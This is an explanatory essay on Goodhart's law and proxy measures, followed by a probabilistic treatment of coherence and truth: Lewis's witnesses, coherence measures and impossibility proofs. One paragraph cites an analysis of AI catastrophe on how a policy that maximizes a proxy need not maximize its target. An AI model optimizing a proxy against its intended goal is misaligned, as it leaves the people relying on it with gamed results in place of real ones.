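# When a measure rises and its target does not: coherence, proxies and Goodhart's law

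## What it would mean for a measure to guarantee its target

People often have to judge something they cannot observe by something they can. Doctors use a blood marker to estimate a patient's chances of survival, and a detective who did not witness the crime looks for the most coherent account of it. Both assume that the observable thing and the thing that matters rise together. Philosophers and economists have studied when that assumption holds. Its failure is best known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical link tends to break down once people use it for control.

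*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a clear example from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In an experiment that randomly assigned users to different versions of the site, a software fault gave one group very poor search results. Microsoft tracked Bing's progress by its share of all searches and by its revenue, and the broken version looked like a success on both. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, even though the search had become worse. People who had not found what they wanted searched again, and they clicked more on the advertisements, which looked relevant beside the poor results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, takes more money for a while and then loses its customers. They predict that loss, but the experiment did not measure it.

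The *target* is the property one cares about, which here is whether people find what they came for. A *measure* is a defined quantity, such as queries per user, that someone can compute or observe and treats as evidence about the target. A measure becomes a *proxy* when people use it in place of the target to judge, choose or reward. Microsoft would have been using queries as a proxy if it had kept the broken version because of the query numbers.

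The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, distinguishes proxies that leave out part of what matters (a department counts publications and ignores their originality) from those that include everything but weigh it wrongly. A proxy may also share no components with its target and only correlate with it. Queries per user is closest to this last kind, and Kohavi and colleagues found the problem with it by breaking it into factors. Queries in a month equal the number of users, times sessions per user, times queries per session. The design of the experiment fixes the number of users in each group. More sessions per user is probably good, since satisfied people come back. More queries per session may mean that people are struggling, and fewer may mean that they have given up. The team therefore made sessions per user a key part of its measure, which is still a proxy but is harder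 to raise by breaking the site.

### Four claims of different strength

Someone who asserts that a measure tracks its target could mean at least four things.

The strongest claim is that a measure M *guarantees* its target T: for any two cases a and b in a stated class, if M(a) > M(b), then T(a) > T(b). A single pair that violates this condition refutes the claim.

A more careful version of the claim applies only when other things are equal, meaning that it compares only cases that match on some list of other factors. It allows no exceptions among those cases, so a single well-matched counterexample refutes it. If nobody has written the list down, a defender can dismiss any counterexample by saying that some other factor differed. Philosophers who hold that coherent stories are more likely to be true usually defend this version.

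Another possible claim is that the target is higher in most cases, meaning that if two cases are drawn at random, the one with the higher measure has the higher target more often than not. Finally, the claim may be only that the target is higher on average, meaning that the gains in the target across all such pairs outweigh the losses.

The order runs from the easiest to refute to the hardest, but the claims do not each imply the next. "Always" implies the other three, but "other things equal" does not imply "in most cases". Among pupils who take the same classes, better grades might always go with more success at college. Across a whole school they need not, because, as Manheim (2018) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, a pupil can raise their grades by taking easier classes without being better prepared for college. "In most cases" also does not imply "on average". Suppose a better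 blood reading goes with one extra month of life in nine comparisons out of ten, and with two years less in the tenth. The average change is then a loss of a month and a half, even though the better reading goes with longer life in most cases.

### Why correlation is weaker than a guarantee

Most evidence that a measure is good comes from correlations, but even a high correlation guarantees little, as the following five cases show.

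| Case | Measure | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orderings on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). With no ties, the formula is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of cases and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Only D and E are out of place, by one rank each, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, which researchers in most fields would consider high. Nine of the ten possible pairs are in the same order on the measure and the target, and the case with the higher measure is on average 1.8 points better on the target. The measure therefore works for most pairs and on average, but not always, because the step from D to E raises the measure and lowers the target.

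That one failure is at the top of the ranking, so anyone who uses the measure to pick a winner picks E, although D was better. The correlation can't show how much better, because it uses only ranks. If the five targets were 10, 20, 30, 1,000 and 31, it would still be 0.9, but the chooser would get 31 instead of 1,000. The same failure can still occur with more data. If there are a hundred cases and only the top two are in the wrong order, the correlation is 0.99999 and the top scorer is still the wrong choice.

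*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, makes the general point that a positive correlation between proxy and target in one body of data does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected target. It adds that this does not mean every proxy becomes harmful, or that optimizing a proxy harder always makes things worse.

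### Four ways a measure comes to be higher

A correlation between a measure and its target describes existing cases, but people mostly want to use it to predict whether raising the measure will also raise the target. That depends on how they raise the measure.

The simplest way is *comparison*. In Manheim's example, an observer sees two pupils, one at the front of a classroom and one at the back, and guesses that the one at the front gets better grades. Manheim assumes that pupils near the front typically do.

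*Selection* means picking the highest scorers from existing cases without altering them. Its success depends on how well the measure tracks its target among those top scorers, even though selection can look like repeated comparison. A measure can be good overall and poor at the top of the range, as with D and E. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Manheim points out that the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest people. A later version of the paper, *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), adds that very tall people tend to be less well coordinated than moderately tall ones.

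With *intervention*, someone acts on the world to change the measure. If the teacher puts the weakest pupils in the front row, the link between seat and grade will probably disappear, because it came largely from the motivation and attention of the pupils who used to sit there. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an example in which the measure goes down instead of up. Sales of wedding rings predict weddings, and we can assume they also predict births a year or so later. Although this correlation is not a coincidence, a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, since couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

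Lastly, the people measured may *change their behaviour* because of the measure. A teacher might notice that pupils who ask questions learn more, and start giving marks for questions. Manheim expects the pupils to ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning, and learning, the target, can then fall. Bing's users also changed their behaviour, but they didn't know about the measure and had no stake in it, so the Bing case belongs under intervention, though the intervention was accidental.

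A link between a measure and its target that holds when the measure is used for comparison may fail for any of its other uses. These failures have different causes, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts by mechanism.

### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern wrote

Goodhart did not write the slogan that most people know as Goodhart's law. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, while discussing how Britain managed its money supply, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He included the paper in a 1984 book under the title *Problems of Monetary Management*, and repeated the wording in a 2006 article. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In a later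 interview, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said that he was better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

That sentence is about a *regularity*, a relation between two quantities that economists had observed while one policy was in force. Steele quotes a more restrained statement of the same idea by Goodhart, that if the policy changed there would be "no guarantee of" the old relationships' "exact continuation in the future". Neither version mentions measures in general or implies that the target gets worse.

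The American social scientist Donald Campbell came closer to that. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more likely it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to track. He was claiming both that the number stops being trustworthy and that the schooling or policing it measures suffers. Campbell offered these claims as pessimistic laws "at least for the U.S. scene" and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

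The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. By "target" she meant a goal that somebody sets. The sentence appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on audit in British universities, and she credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar sentence the year before. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. The degree could lose information in this way even if every student had learned more.

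Strathern's sentence drops Goodhart's "tend to" and replaces "statistical regularity" with "measure". Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, thinks the second change was a real mistake. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature, and this doesn't make temperature a worse measure. The number of smallpox infections remains a very good sign of whether a campaign against smallpox is working. Davies concludes that Goodhart's law is about steering by a stand-in for something one cannot observe, and that the remedy is to aim at the thing itself. This seems right as a reading of Goodhart, but a health ministry trying to reduce smallpox infections sees only *reported* infections, which a clinic under pressure can bring down by reporting fewer. Strathern's version is also too strong because it drops "tend to". John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance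 metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that rewarding or selecting by an imperfect proxy always creates a pressure that tends to make it a worse guide, but they find that the resulting failure is often only partial.

Campbell probably came before Goodhart. He presented a version of his paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, the year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney, and Manheim also gives him priority. Campbell had noticed people exploiting the numbers used to judge them, while Goodhart objected that economists had drawn conclusions from relationships that depended on rules that later changed.

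### Conditional probability and Bayes's theorem

When the target is truth, as it is when people judge a story by its coherence, the four claims need one adjustment. A statement is either true or false and cannot become a little truer. What can rise is its probability, given some evidence. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of the B cases in which A holds too:

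P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

Suppose that over 100 nights burglars break into a warehouse on 10. A neighbour phones the police on 8 of those 10 nights and also, by mistake, on 18 of the 90 quiet ones. The police get 26 calls, of which 8 are right, so the probability of a break-in given a call is 8/26, or about 0.31. The probability of a call given a break-in is a different number, 0.8, and people easily confuse the two. Bayes's theorem gets from one to the other:

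P(break-in | call) = P(call | break-in) × P(break-in) / P(call) = 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

Evidence can make a claim much more probable and still leave it unlikely. The neighbour is four times as likely to call when there is a break-in (0.8) as when there is none (0.2). That ratio is one way to express a source's *reliability*. A call raises the probability of a break-in from 0.10 to 0.31, so most calls are still false alarms.

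Suppose the police now pay the neighbour for each call, and the neighbour phones every night. Calls rise from 26 to 100 while break-ins stay at 10, so the probability of a break-in given a call drops to 0.10, the same as before the phone rang. Bayes's theorem still holds, but the neighbour's behaviour has changed. The probabilities of a call with and without a break-in, which were 0.8 and 0.2, are now both 1. An officer who keeps using the old figures will estimate the probability of a break-in at 0.31 after every call, about three times too high.

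## How coherence is measured, and the first arguments about truth

A call from one neighbour raised the probability of a break-in to 0.31. If a second neighbour, who is just as reliable and has had no contact with the first, calls with the same report, the probability rises to 0.64, so two weak witnesses together make a break-in more likely than not. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each call multiplies them by four.

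Coherentists build a theory of knowledge on cases like this. They hold that our beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, not by a foundation of self-evident truths or raw experience. But a well-made novel also fits together, so coherentists have to explain what the two neighbours have that the novel lacks. They also have to explain what "fitting together" means when people make different claims instead of repeating the same one.

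### Lewis's witnesses

In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis made the classic case for treating agreement as evidence of truth, in a passage on unreliable witnesses that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes. Each report may count for little by itself, and the story may be improbable. But if the witnesses tell the same story without having conferred, then "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". False witnesses have so many stories to choose from that two will rarely choose the same one.

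The effect can be strong. Suppose one of 100 equally likely suspects committed a robbery, and each witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names John, the probability that he did it rises from 0.01 to 0.10. It rises to 0.55 if a second witness names him and to 0.93 if a third does. A witness is 11 times as likely to name John if he is guilty (0.1) as if he is innocent (0.9/99, or about 0.009), so each witness who names him multiplies the odds of his guilt by 11.

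They multiply only because the witnesses are independent. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, explains that each report must depend directly only on the fact it is about. Once we know whether John did it, the first witness's report no longer helps us predict the second's. This is called *conditional independence*, and reports that satisfy it can still be related. If the first witness names John, we should expect the second to name him too, because John is now more likely to be guilty. Witnesses who meet beforehand and agree on a name fail the condition, and so does the novelist, whose sentences all come from one imagination.

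### Can agreement create credibility from nothing?

Lewis thought that each report needed some credibility of its own, however little. Laurence BonJour, the leading coherentist of the 1980s, disagreed. In his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* he wrote that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". If the witnesses are independent, he argued, enough agreement will eventually leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. This mattered a lot to BonJour because if beliefs need some credibility before coherence can help justify them, then coherence is not the only source of their justification.

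Michael Huemer published a proof against BonJour in 1997, and Olsson generalised it. The proof takes three steps for two witnesses who both report a claim A.

1. If the first report is worthless alone, then P(A | report) = P(A). By Bayes's theorem, the witness must be exactly as likely to make the report if A is true as if A is false. The same goes for the second witness.
2. By conditional independence, the probability of getting both reports if A is true is the product of their separate probabilities if A is true. If A is false, it is the product of their separate probabilities if A is false.
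3. The factors in the two products are equal, by step 1, so the products are equal. The pair of reports is as likely if A is false as if it is true, and the probability of A stays where it was.

If ten witnesses each draw a suspect's name from a hat of 100, the chance that they all draw John is 1 in 10²⁰, whether he is guilty or innocent. Their agreement is therefore no evidence of his guilt. Olsson's version of the argument also covers witnesses who report different things, for example one who says that Robert has a gun and another who says that he is a professional criminal. If each report is worthless as evidence and the two are independent, they don't change the probability that both claims are true.

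The proof is valid, but most people who heard ten witnesses name John would conclude that the witnesses had not been picking names at random, and this seems to be the thought behind BonJour's claim. The thought can be made to work if we give up conditional independence. Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that both of two witnesses are honest and saw the culprit, and a 99% chance that both are liars who each name one of the innocent suspects at random. One report against John then leaves the probability of his guilt unchanged at 0.01. Two reports raise it to 0.5, because liars seldom name the same suspect, so agreement is evidence of honesty. The witnesses in this example haven't conferred, but either both are reliable or neither is. The reliability of one person's perceptions and memories, which were BonJour's real subject, may well be linked in the same way.

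Huemer later came to think his proof had formalised independence wrongly. In 2011 he suggested a different condition: once the first witness has reported A, the second is more likely to report it if it is true than if it is false. The two possible liars meet this condition. BonJour's conclusion then follows too easily, because the condition only restates the claim that the second report raises the probability of A when added to the first. Huemer also changed the definition of a worthless report, requiring only that it have no effect when the other witness fails to back it up. But if agreement raises the probability of A, then under this definition a single report must raise it a little even before we hear from the other witness, because the other might agree, and Lewis could accept that consequence.

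Other defences of BonJour depart further from the original question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading on which BonJour meant only that each report leaves its claim at even odds. With 100 suspects, such a report raises the probability that John is the culprit from 0.01 to 0.5, which makes it substantial evidence. Instead of using probability theory, Poston (2021) represents the witnesses in ECHO, Paul Thagard's computer model of explanatory coherence, and finds that the proofs no longer apply there. BonJour gradually gave up his original position. Within probability theory, Lewis was right that agreement between conditionally independent reports can only amplify credibility they already have.

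### Putting a number on coherence

So far the witnesses have all told the same story, but more often people make different claims that support each other, such as that John was at the scene, that he owns the right type of gun and that he paid a large sum into his bank the next day. Lewis called a set of claims "congruent" if each one becomes more probable once we assume the rest. By this definition a set is either congruent or not, with no degrees, and Olsson describes a case that it gets wrong. In a town where only students like parties and only people in their eighties watch birds, a detective hears that the suspect is a student, likes parties, is in his eighties and watches birds. The set is congruent because the first two claims support each other and so do the last two, even though a student is unlikely to be in his eighties.

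The simplest measure to try is the claims' *joint probability*, the probability that they are all true. It fails too, because it doesn't distinguish complete agreement from partial agreement. Two witnesses who both say "Steve did it" agree completely. If one says "Steve, Martin or David" and the other says "Steve, John or James", they agree only in part. In both cases the two claims are true together exactly when Steve did it, so their joint probability is the same.

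Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999 to compare the joint probability with what it would be if the claims had nothing to do with each other:

Shogenji coherence = P(all the claims are true) / (P(A₁) × P(A₂) × … × P(Aₙ)).

Claims that are independent score 1, claims that support each other score more, and claims that conflict score less. There is no upper limit. David Glass and Olsson separately proposed a measure of overlap in 2002:

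Glass-Olsson coherence = P(all the claims are true) / P(at least one of them is true).

This runs from 0, when the claims cannot all be true, to 1, when they are true in exactly the same circumstances.

Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, combine the two ideas. They divide the overlap by the overlap the claims would have if they kept their separate probabilities but were independent. That works out as

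Hartmann-Trpin coherence = Shogenji coherence × (1 − P(not A₁) × … × P(not Aₙ)) / P(at least one is true).

As with Shogenji's measure, independent claims score 1. The table gives the values for two witnesses when there are ten equally likely suspects.

| What the two witnesses say | Joint probability | Shogenji | Glass-Olsson | Hartmann-Trpin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both: Steve | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
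| Both: Steve, Martin or David | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1 | 5.7 |
| One: Steve, Martin or David; the other: Steve, John or James | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The first two rows show the main difference between the older measures. Both pairs of witnesses agree completely, so the overlap is 1 each time, but agreeing on one man out of ten is more remarkable than agreeing on three. Olsson suggests that the overlap captures how far people agree, while Shogenji's formula captures how striking their agreement is.

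Hartmann and Trpin wanted to keep overlap but avoid one of its odd results. At one party, Mr A is very likely to come (0.9), and Ms B, who avoids him, will come with probability 0.9 if he stays away and 0.6 if he comes. At another party, A is unlikely to come (0.1), and B, who likes him, will come with probability 0.5 if he comes and 0.1 if he stays away. "A came" and "B came" seem to fit together better at the second party, but their overlap is higher at the first, 0.55 against 0.26, because both guests are likely to be there. The Hartmann-Trpin measure gives 0.93 for the first party and 4.2 for the second.

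Branden Fitelson's 2003 measure defines the coherence of a set of claims as the average support between its parts. It takes every pair of groups of claims that have no member in common and scores how strongly the truth of one group supports the other, from −1 for contradiction to 1 when one guarantees the other. Three claims require 12 scores, and six require 602. Roche's *Coherence and probability* (2013) averages over the same pairs but scores each by the conditional probability of one group given the other.

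### Cases that the measures rank differently

Roche tries the measures on a murder case that Igor Douven and Wouter Meijs devised. The two claims are that the murderer is Japanese and that the murderer owns a samurai sword. In one version, the murderer could be anyone in a city of ten million, where 1,059 people are Japanese, 1,059 own such a sword, and only 9 belong to both groups. In the other, the murderer lives on a street of 100 people, where 10 are Japanese, 10 own a sword, and 9 belong to both groups.

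| Measure | City | Street |
|---|---|---|
| Shogenji | 80.3 | 9 |
| Hartmann-Trpin | 80.6 | 15.5 |
| Glass-Olsson | 0.004 | 0.82 |
| Fitelson | 0.97559 | 0.97561 |
| Roche | 0.008 | 0.9 |

Roche considers it obvious that the claims fit together far better on the street than in the city, because nearly everyone on the street who fits one description fits the other. Shogenji's formula gives the opposite ranking because it compares the 9 people in the city who fit both descriptions with the number expected by chance, which is about a tenth of a person. Nine is eighty times the expected number. The Hartmann-Trpin measure, which its inventors meant as a compromise, also ranks the city higher. Fitelson's measure gives the two cases almost the same score.

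Fitelson's measure can also jump when hardly anything has changed. On an island with 102 rabbits, 100 are grey and have two ears. If one of the remaining two is grey with one ear and the other is white with two, then "this rabbit is grey" and "this rabbit has two ears" score −0.005, slightly incoherent. If both of the remaining rabbits are white with one ear, the same claims score 1, the maximum.

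Philosophers usually settle such cases by consulting their own sense of what fits together. Koscholke and Jekel (2017) instead gave ten test cases from this literature, including the sword and the rabbits, to 57 participants at the University of Göttingen. Participants chose which of two sets of statements fitted together better and rated each set on a slider. The best measures, among them Roche's and the Glass-Olsson overlap, predicted about 60% of the choices, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. Roche's measure predicted the slider ratings best, with a correlation of 0.84 with the average ratings. But when participants ranked five pairs of statements, about a third of them gave an order that did not even roughly match any of the measures. So people only partly share a sense of coherence. A formula that captures that sense well could also still be a poor guide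 to truth.

### Klein and Warfield's argument

Philosophers call a coherence measure *truth-conducive* if the more coherent of two sets of beliefs is always more likely to be true, other things equal. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that no coherence measure is truth-conducive. In their example, as Olsson summarises it, a detective has strong evidence, including several witnesses, that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder. But another credible witness saw Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding this belief removes the conflict and makes the detective's beliefs more coherent. But the new belief could also be false, so the whole set is now less likely to be true.

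The argument is easier to check with the usual example in this literature, an animal called Tweety. In this example, the probability that Tweety is a bird is 0.5, and so is the probability that Tweety lives on the ground. Few birds live on the ground, so the probability of both is only 0.02. Penguins account for half of that probability, and ostriches and other ground-dwelling birds account for the rest.

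Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety is a ground-dweller. Their claims fit together badly, with a Shogenji coherence of 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.08, far below the neutral value of 1. Rick then says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how the other two can both be right. Adding his claim raises the coherence fiftyfold, to 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01) = 4, but halves the joint probability, which is the target, from 0.02 to 0.01.

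The Hartmann-Trpin coherence also rises, from 0.06 to 3.1, but the Glass-Olsson overlap falls from 0.020 to 0.010, along with the joint probability. This fall does not count in the overlap measure's favor. Adding a claim can never make it more likely that all the claims are true, or less likely that at least one is, so the overlap can never rise when a story gets longer. Hartmann and Trpin consider this inability to rise perhaps the measure's most serious fault, since the penguin clearly makes the story more coherent.

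Klein and Warfield's reasoning does not depend on the particular probabilities in the Tweety example. Adding a claim that the rest of the story does not already guarantee always lowers the story's joint probability. If explanations work by adding claims, then every good explanation makes the story less likely to be true. This conclusion is suspicious because the same reasoning would count equally against a detective who finds the twin's birth certificate.

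### Counting the reports as evidence

Luc Bovens and Olsson identified the weak point in this argument in 2002. The probabilities 0.02 and 0.01 apply to the claims about Tweety before anyone has reported anything. But when we compare the two stories, we have heard from Jane and Carl in one case and from Jane, Carl and Rick in the other, and their reports are evidence. We should therefore compare the probability of two claims given two reports with the probability of three claims given three reports. Bovens and Olsson gave an example in which the longer, more coherent story is the more probable one.

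To see when this happens we need a formula for the probability of a set of claims after independent sources have reported them. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, derive one. They assume that all the sources are equally reliable: each reports its claim with probability p if it is true and with a lower probability q if it is false. If exactly i of the n claims are false, then i of the reports are mistaken and n − i are correct, so the probability of getting all n reports is qⁱ × pⁿ⁻ⁱ. Let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i of the claims are false, so that a₀ is the joint probability. Bayes's theorem then gives

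P(all true | all reported) = pⁿa₀ / (pⁿa₀ + qpⁿ⁻¹a₁ + q²pⁿ⁻²a₂ + … + qⁿaₙ).

Dividing above and below by pⁿ, and writing x for q/p, simplifies this to

P(all true | all reported) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

A source with x near 0 almost never reports a falsehood, and one with x = 1 is equally likely to report a claim whether it is true or false. For the neighbour who phoned the police, x is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With one claim, the formula gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 0.31, as before.

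For Jane and Carl, a₀ is 0.02. The probability that exactly one of them is wrong, a₁, is 0.96, because Tweety is probably either a bird that flies or some other kind of animal that doesn't. The probability that both are wrong, a₂, is 0.02. If x is 0.2, the probability that both are right is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.96 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.04) ≈ 0.09.

With Rick there are three claims. All are true if Tweety is a penguin (a₀ = 0.01), and exactly one is false if Tweety is an ostrich or something similar (a₁ = 0.01). The flying birds and the ground animals that aren't birds now make two claims false (a₂ = 0.96), and the remaining animals make all three false (a₃ = 0.02). The probability that everyone is right is

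0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.96 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.008) ≈ 0.20.

So the longer story is about twice as likely to be true as the shorter one was, because the most likely alternative has become less probable. Before Rick spoke, that alternative required one witness to have made a mistake. Now it requires two independent mistakes.

This is consistent with the rule that a longer story cannot be more probable than part of it. Given all three reports, the probability that Tweety is a ground-dwelling bird of any kind is 0.24, which is higher than the 0.20 for all three claims together. Rick's report has raised the probability of what Jane and Carl said, even though neither mentioned penguins.

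The formula combines three things that should affect our confidence in a story: how probable it was beforehand, how reliable the sources are, and how the remaining probability is spread over stories with one falsehood, two falsehoods and so on. Coherence enters through the last of these. People seem to take account of all three. Harris and Hahn (2009), in *Bayesian rationality in evaluating multiple testimonies*, asked participants how far they believed sets of witness reports, and found that the answers depended on prior beliefs, the reliability of the witnesses and the coherence of their reports.

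Bovens and Olsson's reply refutes Klein and Warfield's argument, but it does not show that more coherence means more truth, because whether Rick's penguin helps depends on how reliable everyone is.

| x (lower means more reliable) | Jane and Carl both right, after two reports | All three right, after three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.172 | 0.485 |
| 0.2 | 0.094 | 0.198 |
| 0.6 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
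| 1 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

The order switches at an x of about 0.49. With sources less reliable than that, the more coherent story is again the less likely one, and with useless sources the probabilities are Klein and Warfield's original figures. Hartmann and Trpin (2024), in *A New Posterior Probability-Based Measure of Coherence*, have since included reliability in their measure of coherence. They divide the probability of the claims after the reports by what it would be if the claims were independent, and call one set more coherent than another only if its value is higher at every level of reliability. They accept that some pairs of stories then can't be ranked.

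A defender of the older measures could require coherence to track truth only among sources that are equally and reasonably reliable. Shogenji's formula fails even this weaker test. Suppose two witnesses with x = 0.2 agree on a claim with a prior probability of 0.01, and two equally reliable witnesses agree on a claim with a prior probability of 0.99. The first pair has a coherence of 100 and the second 1.01, but after the reports the first claim has a probability of 0.20 and the second is almost certain. Shogenji wanted to compare only sets whose separate probabilities have the same product, which would exclude this example. Olsson objects that this product is the denominator of Shogenji's formula, so fixing it restricts how much the coherence can vary. It would be like testing whether density affects weight using only objects of the same volume and a limited range of weights.

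The overlap measure can mislead when the number of witnesses differs. In Olsson's example, two people who watched the roll of a die both say that it came up one, an overlap of 1. At another roll, 99 of a hundred people say "one" and the last says "one or two". The overlap drops to 0.5, though anyone would be more confident in the hundred. One could compare only stories with the same number of claims, but that adds to the list of things to hold equal. Bovens and Hartmann, and separately Olsson, later proved that no formula avoids such counterexamples.

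## Proofs that more coherence does not guarantee more truth

Each counterexample so far applies to only one formula for coherence, so a coherentist could reply that nobody has found the right formula yet. The proofs by Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) rule out that reply, because they cover every formula that computes coherence from the probabilities of the claims, including ones nobody has invented yet.

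Both proofs assume conditions that favour the coherentist. The sources are conditionally independent, and each is credible enough that a single report raises the probability of its claim. The proofs also compare only stories whose sources are equally reliable. Otherwise, a less coherent story could be more probable just because its witnesses were better.

### Three witnesses in two villages

*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) gives a proof that requires only one pair of examples. The paper presents them as lists of probabilities, which are easier to follow as a story. A thief is equally likely to be any of the 100 residents of a village. One witness reports that the thief is left-handed, another that he has a beard and a third that he walks with a limp. In village S, 5 residents fit all three descriptions, 30 fit exactly two, 10 fit exactly one and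 55 fit none. In village T, the numbers are 5, 20, 70 and 5.

Before anyone reports, the probability that all three claims are true is 0.05 in both villages. To find the probability after the reports, we use the formula for reported sets, in which a lower x means more reliable sources. We multiply the number of residents in each group by x once for every witness who would have to be wrong, and add up the results. We then divide 5, the number of residents who fit all three claims, by that sum.

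| Residents who fit | S, good witnesses (x = 0.1) | T, good witnesses (x = 0.1) | S, poor witnesses (x = 0.5) | T, poor witnesses (x = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three descriptions | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exactly two | 3 | 2 | 15 | 10 |
| Exactly one | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| None | 0.055 | 0.005 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability that all three claims are true | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

If the witnesses are good, the main danger is that one of them is wrong. More residents fit exactly two descriptions in S than in T, so the story is less likely to be true in S. If the witnesses are poor, two of them could easily be wrong. T has 70 residents who fit only one description, so the story is then less likely to be true in T. The order switches at x = 0.2.

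A measure of coherence that depends only on the claims and their probabilities ranks the two villages the same way whatever the witnesses are like. If it ranks S higher, it is wrong when x is 0.1, and if it ranks T higher, it is wrong when x is 0.5. This holds however the measure arrives at its ranking.

Both familiar measures rate S as more coherent than T. The overlap is 0.11 in S and 0.05 in T. If the three features are equally common within each village, the Shogenji coherence is 2.2 in S and 0.69 in T. Most people would probably also call S more coherent, since someone in T with one of the features usually lacks the other two. But with good witnesses, the story is more likely to be true in T.

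Bovens and Hartmann also give an example with only two claims. The probabilities that none, one or both are false are 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 for the first pair, and 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 for the second. The second pair is more likely to be true at x = 0.1 (0.85 against 0.74), but the first is more likely to be true at x = 0.5 (0.35 against 0.29). A coherentist could attribute this reversal to the pairs' different joint probabilities. When two pairs have the same joint probability, their order can't reverse, because the pair with the smaller chance of exactly one falsehood is more likely to be true at every x. The theorem therefore needs at least three claims, as in the village example, where the order reverses even though the joint probabilities are the same.

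For four or more claims, Bovens and Hartmann show how to construct counterexamples. They take a little probability away from the cases with, say, two false claims, then give a third of it to the cases with one false claim and the rest to the cases with three. The old and new sets then swap ranks at x = 0.5.

### Two witnesses who name the same person

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, gets a similar result from the simplest case of agreement, in which two witnesses assert the same claim A. With probability r, a witness is completely reliable. Otherwise the witness is guessing, and asserts A with probability p, which is also the prior probability of A. For example, in a line-up of ten equally likely suspects, a witness who saw nothing picks one at random, so p is 0.1. We know r but not whether either witness is reliable, so their agreement can be evidence about the witnesses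 as well as about the culprit. Olsson thinks this model is closer to what Lewis had in mind than one with a fixed x.

If A is true, each witness asserts it with probability r + (1 − r)p. If A is false, only a guesser asserts it, so the probability is (1 − r)p. Because the witnesses are independent, we square these numbers for two of them, and Bayes's theorem gives

P(A | both assert A) = (r + (1 − r)p)² / [(r + (1 − r)p)² + (1 − r)²p(1 − p)].

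Olsson's version, (p + r(1 − p))² / (p + r²(1 − p)), is the same formula multiplied out. Two identical claims have a Shogenji coherence of 1/p, which here equals the number of suspects.

| Suspects (also the Shogenji coherence) | Probability of A if r = 0.2 | Probability of A if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.988 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.999 |

Increasing the number of suspects from two to ten raises the coherence from 2 to 10. This makes the witnesses' claim more likely to be true if they are probably reliable, but less likely if they are probably guessing.

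Adding suspects makes each one less likely to be guilty to begin with, but it also makes two guessers less likely to agree, so agreement between the witnesses is better evidence that they saw something. The probability of A is lowest where p = r/(1 + r). For r = 0.2, this is at six suspects. For r = 0.8, it is at p = 0.44, so with two or more equally likely suspects, adding another always raises the probability.

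Where this lowest point falls depends on r, so Olsson can find a counterexample to any measure that gives different scores to different values of p. Suppose two claims each have a prior probability below one half.

1. If the measure gives the less probable claim the higher score, choose an r so small that the lowest point lies below both values of p. In that range the probability after the reports rises with p, so the claim with the higher score is less likely to be true.
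2. If the measure gives the more probable claim the higher score, choose an r so close to 1 that the lowest point lies above both values. There the probability after the reports falls as p rises, so again the claim with the higher score is less likely to be true.

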